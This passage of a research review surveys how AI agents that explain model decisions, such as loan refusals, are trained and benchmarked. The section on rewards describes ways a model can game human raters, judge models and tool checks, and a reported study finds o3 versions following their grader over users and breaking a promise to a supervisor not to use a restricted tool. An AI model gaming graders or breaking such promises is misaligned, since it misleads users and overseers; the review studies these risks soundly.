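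The videos are staged, and everyday explanations fail more often. For *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) collected 399 conversations (3,457 turns) from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Annotators used the same labels and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how satisfied the person asking seemed. Only 0.5 percent of turns tested prior knowledge, compared with 7.2 percent in the videos.

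A model trained to avoid whatever appears in low-scoring conversations would wrongly learn to stop checking whether people understand. The Reddit corpus contains just 17 turns that test understanding, and about half are in conversations with the lowest score. Alshomary and colleagues suspect that people check only after an explanation has gone wrong. The experts in the videos, however, check regularly.

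Both corpora are small, and Wachsmuth and Alshomary doubt that theirs is large enough to train a dialogue system directly. More importantly, an agent can't learn from a conversation about black holes whether income raised a loan applicant's risk. Training on such conversations may even be harmful, because a model can copy the experts' confident tone without having the knowledge that justifies it.

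Instructions can replace some of this training. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had Llama 3.1 explain a board game, black holes or sleep to 277 people. When prompted to monitor the listener's understanding and adapt, the model asked more questions to check understanding, and participants sent 9.3 messages on average instead of 8.2. But it adapted inconsistently and still tended to monologue. Newer models may do better with the same prompt.

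### EMCEE writes its own conversations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, knew of only one dataset of people discussing AI explanations. It has 60 conversations in which participants believed they were chatting with a program, while an expert typed the answers. That was too few for training, so the researchers built EMCEE, a system that learns from conversations it has written itself. It works in rounds:

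1. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text, writes 2,000 conversations about explanations of an image classifier's predictions. The explanations come from four attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME.
2. A repetition penalty discourages the model from reusing words that have already appeared in that round.
3. A hallucination detector reads each answer. If it judges the answer false, the program deletes the question and the answer.
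4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining conversations, and the new version writes the next batch.

They ran five rounds. The penalty changes how the model picks its next word. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for word *i*, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(z_i/(T+\theta\,\mathbb{1}(i\in G))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(z_j/(T+\theta\,\mathbb{1}(j\in G))\big)}$$

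*G* is the set of words already used in the round, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 for those words and 0 for all others. The temperature *T*, which controls randomness, was 1.2, and θ was 1.1, so the program divides the score of a new word by 1.2 and that of a used word by 2.3. For a score of 4.6, this lowers the word's weight from about 46 to 7. If the score is negative, the larger divisor raises the weight instead, so a used word that was unlikely becomes a little more likely.

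The researchers collected 1,500 sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, half of them false, to train the detector. For example, one true sentence states that LIME can explain any model it can test with altered inputs, and its false counterpart states that LIME works only with models designed for it. The detector classified 79.5 percent of unseen sentences correctly.

Suppose a fifth of the generated answers are false and the detector is equally accurate on true and false ones. Of 1,000 answers, it would keep 636 true and 41 false ones, reducing the false share from 20 to 6 percent. The next version of the model would still be trained on those 41 false answers. If the detector consistently misses some kind of error, repeated rounds could make that error more common.

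The detector also sees only the answer, not the picture or the attribution chart. It can reject a false claim about how SHAP works, but it can't tell whether the classifier relied on a dog's ears. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they filtered out factual errors but not unfaithful statements. So EMCEE's training doesn't address the type of hallucination that matters most to someone asking about a particular decision.

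The automatic test compared EMCEE's answers with the expert's in 42 of the human conversations. With two example conversations in the prompt, BLEU-4, which measures shared runs of up to four words, was 0.081 for the original LLaVA-1.5, 0.141 for EMCEE without the detector and 0.172 with it. Word overlap is weak evidence of truth, since "income raised your risk" and "income lowered your risk" differ by only one word.

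The human evaluation was more informative. Sixty people without a background in explainable AI looked at explanations from three image classifiers and had to pick the most accurate classifier. A third then talked to EMCEE, a third talked to the original model and a third reread the material for 15 minutes. Then everyone repeated the task. The table averages the results over the four attribution methods.

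| Group | Correct choices before (%) | Correct choices after (%) | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the material | 45 | 47 | +0.03 |
| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | 46 | 54 | +0.30 |
| Talked to EMCEE | 46 | 67 | +0.88 |

The conversations with EMCEE clearly helped, though only five people per group saw each attribution method. The researchers also chose images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so the task tested whether people could read a helpful chart but didn't test whether they would notice a misleading one.

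EMCEE's users trusted the explanation methods more after their conversations, even though perhaps one answer in six was wrong. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each system and rated 83 percent of EMCEE's as factually correct, compared with 72 percent for the original model.

### Decisions with known weights

A bank needs examples of correct reports to train a lending model to report how much income mattered. But nobody knows what the correct report would be for a decision that a language model has already made. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the weight given to each factor themselves.

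The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, which closely matched the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87).

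Next, they asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and those the models used.

| What the model had learned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
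|---|---|---|
| Neither the choices nor the reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The choices, and reports for other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so general knowledge about what people like in a flat couldn't have produced these results. The training made a real difference, but a correlation of 0.74 allows many mistakes. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, a reported weight would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. An applicant would too often hear that something had counted against her when it had helped.

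The skill also carried over to 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. When the models assumed what each one would want, report training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than the test with random weights, because a model that assumes people want large flats can also guess that it gave size a positive weight.

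Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have directly taught them to describe themselves in terms that match those choices. Whether they introspected might not matter to an applicant if the report was right, but it affects whether the skill would extend to other kinds of decisions. The researchers tested only choices between two options with five numerical attributes.

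### Training on the results of experiments

Researchers can also get correct answers by changing something in the explained model or its input and recording what happens. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of such experiments in words. In one task, which builds on the hint experiments described earlier, the researchers run the explained model with and without a hint such as "Hint: B" and record any change in its answer. The explainer learns to predict whether and how the answer will change without running the test.

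In another task, the explained model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of the model's activations with ones from a matching sentence about Rome, and the explainer predicts whether the output will change, and to what. A prediction is fully correct only if both parts are right. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the explained model.

| Explainer | Removing the hint: fully correct (%) | Replacing activations: fully correct (%) |
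|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, but the answer changed in roughly half. This fits the earlier finding that models often don't mention hints when explaining their answers. Training corrected much of the problem, and the trained model explained itself better than another model of similar size did.

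Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. Results from another task, describing which kinds of text activate a pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that the advantage comes from having activations similar to those of the model being explained. The closely related Llama 3 8B described the patterns as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse even at its best. The self-explaining model also needed little training data, reaching 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure, with 0.8 percent of the data.

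These tasks differ in how reliable their reference answers are. Anyone can rerun the model to check whether removing a hint changes its answer. But the pattern descriptions come from automated labelling, and they matched the model's activations slightly less well than the trained explainer's descriptions did. An explainer that copied the labelled descriptions perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

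The skill generalised from the isolated patterns used in training to whole activations, but the researchers trained a separate explainer for each type of question, and their hints all had the same simple form. A bank would need its own data, which it could collect by running its lending model on thousands of applications, changing the income in each, and recording which decisions flip. It should keep the original lending model to make decisions, because fine-tuning a copy to explain may change how the copy decides. Li and colleagues warn that people could rely too heavily on such explanations, and say that in high-stakes cases someone must always check them with more rigorous methods.

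### Audited distillation

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (August 2026) describes training on narratives that have passed an audit. Its test case is the effect of advanced maths courses on whether American students go to a four-year college. A statistical model estimates the effect for each student, and an explanation tool splits the estimate into an average, contributions from the student's characteristics and a remainder. A large language model then turns these numbers into a narrative with a recommendation.

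Before a narrative enters the training set, programs check that its sums add up and that each number comes from the tool's output. Other checks test whether the narrative cites the characteristics that influenced the estimate and whether the recommendation follows from that estimate. The writer can't invent reasons, because every interpretive phrase must come from a short list based on the statistical model. About 7,300 accepted narratives cost less than $4 to write. A version of Gemma 4 with about two billion active parameters then learned to produce the estimate, explanation and recommendation from a student's details alone. Training took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

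In one narrative, the estimated effect is 0.215, slightly below the average of 0.229. The text lists five contributions, such as −0.046 for attending a private school and +0.038 for a below-average family background. Every number in the text is right, but it leaves out the +0.020 that the tool couldn't explain, which is larger than the 0.014 gap between this student and the average.

The researchers also simulated data for which they knew the true effects. They trained the small model once on perfect estimates and once on estimates from a realistic statistical model. In the version shown here, the treatment helps 97 percent of people.

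| Result for the small model | Trained on perfect estimates | Trained on realistic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true effects | 0.925 | 0.723 |
| Cited characteristics that were irrelevant (%) | 0 | 26 |
| Narratives with every number traceable (%) | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| People the treatment would harm who were advised to take it (%) | 29 | 100 |

The narratives passed the number check equally often in both conditions, even though a quarter of the reasons in one set were spurious. Most of the harm came from the statistical model, which recommended treatment for 93 percent of the people whom treatment would hurt. But even with perfect estimates, the small model was wrong about 29 percent of these people, probably because such cases were rare in its training data.

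The same thing happened with the real students. The statistical model advised against the course for 34 of the 1,834 students in the test set, and the small model recommended it to all 34. It still agreed with the statistical model 98.1 percent of the time, the same score it would get by recommending the course to every student, and 98.8 percent of its narratives passed the audit of the text. A bank that trained an agent this way should therefore count errors separately for applicants with unusual results.

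### What each reward lets a model exploit

The methods above train a model to imitate examples. Developers can also let it write its own explanations and use reinforcement learning to reward the better ones. The model may then earn the reward in ways the developers didn't intend.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What the model can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | The listener finds the answer satisfying | Her inability to see what the explained model did |
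| Judge model's score | Another language model approves the text | Errors the judge tends to miss and wording it favours |
| Agreement with a tool | The claims match the tool's output | Vague claims, omissions and the tool's own errors |
| Success at predicting behaviour | The explanation helps predict what the explained model will do | Easy test cases and inputs that vary together |

**Human ratings** help show whether an explanation is clear, but they can penalise a necessary correction. In the Reddit conversations, 59 percent of the turns expressing disagreement were in conversations with the lowest score and only 2 percent in those with the highest. Some of that disagreement probably came from dissatisfied listeners. Still, a model rewarded with such scores could learn not to contradict an applicant who wrongly believes her income counted against her.

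**A judge model** is cheaper, but its mistakes become part of the reward. Li and colleagues' judge agreed with people 81 percent of the time when comparing two descriptions. That may be adequate for ranking systems, but a model makes many thousands of attempts during training, and any false claim the judge regularly accepts will be rewarded. The risk is greater if the judge is given only the text, because it can then assess only how plausible an explanation sounds. DeepSeek-R1 approved nearly everything in the verification study described earlier, so using it as the judge would have taught a model very little about accuracy.

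**Agreement with a tool** is much harder to fake, since a program can compare each claim with a number from the tool. But if the score ignores missing claims, a model can avoid errors by giving a vague answer such as "several aspects of your finances affected the result." The reward has to require the most important inputs and their directions. The reward also can't correct the tool's errors, so it would reinforce the false sentence about the credit model that never reads income.

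**Predicting behaviour** comes closest to what the applicant needs, because the explained model supplies the right answer. But the test cases must be chosen carefully. Suppose a bank removes one document from each of 1,000 applications and the decision changes in 20. An agent that always predicts "no change" is right 98 percent of the time but never identifies a document that mattered. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using about equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers and by scoring the two groups separately before averaging.

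Inputs that vary together can also make a wrong explanation look right. If people with certain incomes tend to ask for large loans, an explanation that cites income can predict many decisions of a model that uses only loan size. Testing the explanation on more ordinary applications won't reveal the mistake, but changing income while keeping the loan size the same will.

A self-explaining model could also earn this reward by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want this, for example when the stated reason is better than the real one. But changing the model's behaviour wouldn't make its explanation true of a loan it had already refused. Developers can prevent such changes by keeping the explained model fixed while they train the explainer.

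The rewards work better in combination. Developers could first reject explanations whose claims fail a check against the tool or the model being explained, then use human ratings to choose the clearest of the rest. A pleasant style could then no longer make up for false claims, at least for claims that the check covers.

### When a model learns what its grader wants

Even an accurate reward can train a model to aim to satisfy the grader rather than do the task. A model that tells the truth and one that says whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the truth. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The tests covered only coding and honesty tasks, not explanations, but the results bear on any agent trained with a grader.

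They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards a behaviour, such as a certain coding style, while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy showed the behaviour:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader wants it} - \text{rate when the grader wants the opposite}$$

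The gap is negative if a model ignores its grader and follows its users, and it increases the more the model follows the grader. The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On the coding tasks, the gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

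*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

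These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so the numbers don't predict how a finished product would behave. But they suggest a risk for explaining agents. Developers can grade explanations accurately when they know the answer, as with Plunkett and colleagues' random weights. A model that learned to satisfy the grader might report its weights honestly in those cases but give a loan applicant a reason that is only convincing, because her question doesn't look like one anyone will check.

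Researchers could test for this by teaching one copy of an explaining agent that its grader rewards accurate reasons and another that it rewards convincing ones, then asking both about decisions with known weights. If the second copy got the direction of more weights wrong, that would show that the agent's accuracy depends on what it has learned about the grader's rewards.

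## Which benchmarks would show that an explaining agent is reliable

Benchmarks, like training, need correct answers, which are hard to find for explanations. Researchers have tried building small systems whose workings they know, reusing explanations that experts have published, testing whether an explanation predicts the model's next decision, and using other language models to grade explanations. An agent can do well on any one of these tests and still give a misleading explanation to a user, such as a loan applicant.

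### Systems whose workings the researchers know

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language model agents can work out what each of more than 2,000 small functions does. The agent can't read a function's code, so it can only choose inputs, run the function and look at the outputs. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. Others do arithmetic, rearrange letters or score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport.

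The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Its results depended heavily on the scoring method. On functions that rearrange letters, it succeeded 23 percent of the time when it had to write code that gave the right outputs, but scored 82 percent when it described the functions in words. Another language model scored each description by using it to pick the matching example out of three, so a vague description could pass. An explaining agent also answers in words, so a lenient test could easily make its answers look better than they are.

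In one transcript, GPT-4 investigated a function that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 6. It ran the function on the whole numbers from −50 to 50 and received correct outputs, including 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. It then reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. That description implies a value of 0.7 at *x* = 3, where the function actually returns about 9.7. GPT-4 ran the experiment correctly but misreported the result, much as language models misreport SHAP values. Llama-2, a weaker model, often invented outputs instead of running the function.

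Agents also missed exceptions that affected only some inputs, and they tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten starting words, two of them relevant, its score on the hidden concepts rose from 56 to 89 percent. Further experiments of its own did not improve that score, but they raised its score on factual relations from 74 to 92 percent.

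The same group then built MAIA, which experiments on models that process images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it investigates a neuron, a single unit of a network. MAIA finds the photographs that activate the neuron most and generates new pictures. It then edits the new pictures, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, to see whether the activation changes.

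The researchers made 85 artificial neurons from an image-recognition program so that they would know the correct description of each. One, for example, responds to a dog only if there is also a leash. Human judges compared descriptions with the true concept and preferred MAIA's to those of human experts 53 percent of the time, but this doesn't measure how often either description was right. MAIA also drew conclusions from too few examples and favoured evidence for its existing hypothesis. To limit this, it can have a fresh copy of its language model, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, describe the images.

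When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer language model, the first run produced no description for about 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in another. A benchmark that repeats such runs until they produce a description should still report the failures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents an agent that reviews its own conclusions and performs better than agents that don't. The agent did less well on models with planted demographic patterns that contradict common ones, probably because its language model is biased toward the common ones. A reliability test therefore needs some planted patterns that contradict common associations.

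*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the loan example. It trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten inputs, such as whether to buy a car given its year and colour. Each model follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to state their true reasons, a third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to give confident reasons that mention only irrelevant inputs.

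Zhong and colleagues showed an agent ten of a model's decisions and had it predict others. When the model's stated reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside the model. When the reasons were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each input pushes the output raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. They conclude that unless the tester controls what the explained model reveals when asked, a tool may get credit for information the agent could have obtained just by asking.

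### Published findings as the answer key

Researchers can also ask an agent to explain something that human experts have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together perform a task. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

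Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments, revised the hypotheses and described what the component does. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the experts' explanations. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. When the researchers instead gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, it did about as well as the agent.

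The answer key was itself flawed, so we can't conclude that the agent's experiments were pointless. Experts had labelled one component a "previous-token head", one that looks at the word or word part just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them, yet an agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

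Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. Without running any experiments, it could list the components of the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles, and GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised them too. For another task, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one. The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude's responses never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms.

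To test whether Claude used the evidence, the researchers mixed shuffled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 percent of the data was shuffled, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

Their alternative test needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers applied this to attention heads, components that move information between words. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines where it looks, and another (OV) determines what it passes on. They swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

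$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions for the next word change after the swap, and is 0 if they don't change. The agent groups together heads that supposedly do the same job. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score suggests that the head belongs in another group. The table gives average silhouette scores.

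| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random but usually worse than the experts'. Even the experts' scores are far below the maximum of 1, which is another reason to doubt that their labels are a perfect reference. The bigger limitation is that the swap test checks only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly would get the same score even if it described all of them wrongly.

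*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small networks derived from short computer programs. These networks have no famous analyses for an agent to remember, and the programs show what each of the 163 components does. Four language models had to give each component one of five role labels, describe what it does in words and work out the circuit's overall task.

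| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of the description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Label accuracy overstates how well the agents perform. The most common label, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. Qwen3 got two thirds of the labels right, but its descriptions scored only 0.25. The description score is more relevant because a listener hears the description.

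The stronger models usually began with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They more often failed later, by designing an incomplete test, writing code that crashed, or never settling the question. Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

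### Predicting the model's next decision

An applicant needs an explanation partly to predict what the model would do if her application were different. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into a test called counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads a model's answer and explanation, then either predicts the model's answer to a new, related question or replies that the explanation doesn't give enough information to predict it. A good explanation has to let the observer make correct predictions about many new questions.

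Suppose a lending model decides only on loan size and refuses every loan above 12,000. It has refused an applicant who earns 30,000 and asked for 20,000. One agent tells her, "Your income was too low for a loan of that size." Another tells her, "The model refuses all loans above 12,000, whatever else is in the application." An observer then predicts the model's decisions on four altered versions of her application, first using only general knowledge of banks and then with each explanation.

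| Altered application | Model's decision | Prediction with no explanation | With the income explanation | With the limit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of 10,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Income of 60,000 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Loan of 10,000, income of 15,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| A guarantor for the loan | Refuse | Approve | Can't tell | Refuse |
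| **Correct predictions** | | **1 of 4** | **1 of 3** | **4 of 4** |

The false explanation sounds reasonable because it repeats what the observer already believed about banks, so it doesn't improve the observer's predictions. Measuring this requires comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this by hiding the explanation in the first phase and showing it in the second.

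The false explanation would have done well if the tester had only reduced the loan and kept the income at 30,000. The test also measures what a particular observer can learn from an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. A true explanation full of technical terms might therefore fail with applicants and pass with engineers.

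The method suits yes-or-no decisions better than long texts. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that its news summaries include the key event. From this explanation, a reader can predict that a summary of an article on the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's exact words.

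*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, looks for odd behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After CHIVE renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in one of 30 runs.

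Each experiment becomes a test question about whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by no more than 15. The answer comes from rerunning the model, so it doesn't depend on whether CHIVE's theory about the cause was right. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

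The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked it to predict the results, with or without tools for reading the explained model's activations. Its predictions did not improve with activation oracles, the description writers from Anthropic or a tool that lists active features. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but the descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit mattered.

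An accurate tool can get no credit here, because a true statement adds nothing if the predictor had already inferred it from the conversation. But the result still raises doubts about testing tools on planted behaviours, since success with those evidently doesn't guarantee success with natural ones. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, including in some of the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues.

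An agent that explains a separate predictive model faces another version of the prediction test, which is whether it can work out what the model does from its printed form. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 tests of this. In one example, a language model sees only the formula

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

It correctly predicts that *y* is 5.97 when *x*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and the other inputs are 0. It fails the reverse question, which is to find the input value that produces a given *y*. An applicant who asks how much less she should borrow is asking a reverse question. Other tests cover which inputs matter, how the output responds to a change and what shape the model has.

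GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the tests for ordinary linear regression and 17 percent for TabPFN, a neural network that was the most accurate of the standard models. The researchers then had coding agents design new kinds of model that score well on both accuracy and readability. One predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o passed 71 percent of the tests for it. GPT-4o is old by now, and a stronger language model would presumably do better on the same printouts. An agent that can run the model also doesn't have to rely on the printout alone, so a benchmark should record which questions it answered by reading the model and which by running it.

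### Language models as judges

A program can't check some qualities of an explanation, such as clarity, against a correct answer. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other tools on eight qualities, including simplicity, clarity and faithfulness, using a scale from 1 to 7. The model gave its ratings in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's, high enough to be useful for comparing how different formats come across to readers.

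Agreement between the judge and people is much weaker support for the faithfulness ratings. In the paper's illustrative example, the judge is told that a model classified a tumour as benign and that SHAP ranked average radius and texture as the two most important inputs. In the role of an end user, it rates the explanation's faithfulness 3 out of 7. But it can't run the model to check whether those two inputs affected the result. People who see the same chart can't check this either, and they could agree closely with the judge because both are reacting to how the explanation looks.

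Some technical metrics test the model, much as TalkToModel did when it changed the highest-ranked inputs. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly point out that such metrics capture narrow properties and miss how people understand an explanation, which is a reason to report technical scores separately from scores for human understanding.

Language models judge more reliably when they are given the correct answer. Khan and colleagues gave two different models the true role of each component and kept the lower of the two scores, which reduces the advantage of an agent built on the same model as one of the judges. They then compared a sample of the scores with human ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for the descriptions and 0.8 for the overall task.

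### Right every time

Most benchmarks report a model's average accuracy, but an applicant may ask the same question twice or phrase it differently from her neighbour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the effect of repeating and varying questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and every model answered each version six times.

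If *c* of the *n* = 6 answers are right, the chance that *k* = 4 of them, drawn at random, are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83 percent, but its score for four draws is 5/15, or 33 percent. The family score multiplies the results for the four versions, so it is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

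| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right four times on the same version (%) | Right four times on all four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. For the twelve best, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any mistake had mistakes in only one of the four versions, so a tester who used just one wording would usually have missed the problem.

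These rates don't carry over directly to explanations. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. On families without pictures, the best nine models scored 83 to 97 percent. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. This cause is more relevant to explanations, because a narrator makes a similar mistake when it assumes savings must have helped an applicant.

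None of the explanation benchmarks above scores agents this strictly. Haklay and colleagues, for example, ran each analysis three times but averaged the results, which hides whether the agent explained the same component correctly each time.

### A test for an agent that converses

These benchmarks suggest how to test an agent that a bank wants to offer to its applicants.

1. The tester trains several lending models on rules that she has chosen, as in Pando. Some rules should be surprising, such as one that counts savings against the applicant. Some models should ignore income even though it varies with loan size. She generates new rules for each round so that the agent can't have learned them in training.
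2. She writes questions that the rules answer, questions that no analysis of the model can answer, and questions with a false premise.
3. She writes each question in four wordings and asks each one six times in fresh conversations.
4. Follow-up turns challenge the answer, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes without one.
5. A program compares each claim with the rule, using measures such as value, sign and rank accuracy where they apply. Two judges read whatever the program can't score.
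6. Finally, an observer reads each conversation and predicts the model's decisions on altered applications.

Most of these parts exist separately.

| Part of the test | Example | Correct response | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the rule | "Did my savings help?" | "No, they counted against you." | Pando's models, but no conversation |
| Question that needs a new run | "Would a loan of 10,000 have been approved?" | The result of running the model | CHIVE's method of editing and rerunning |
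| Question the model can't answer | "Why does the bank look at income?" | Decline, and say who might know | A list of questions without a suitable tool, but no scored test |
| False premise | "Why did my income count against me?" | "It didn't." | Tests about facts of the world |
| Pressure without a reason | "I still think it was my age." | Keep the answer | Long arguments about facts of the world |
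| A valid correction | "My income is 40,000, not 30,000." | Run the analysis again | No scored test on explanations |
| Repetition and rewording | The same question in four wordings | The right answer every time | Humanity's First Exam, for simple puzzles |

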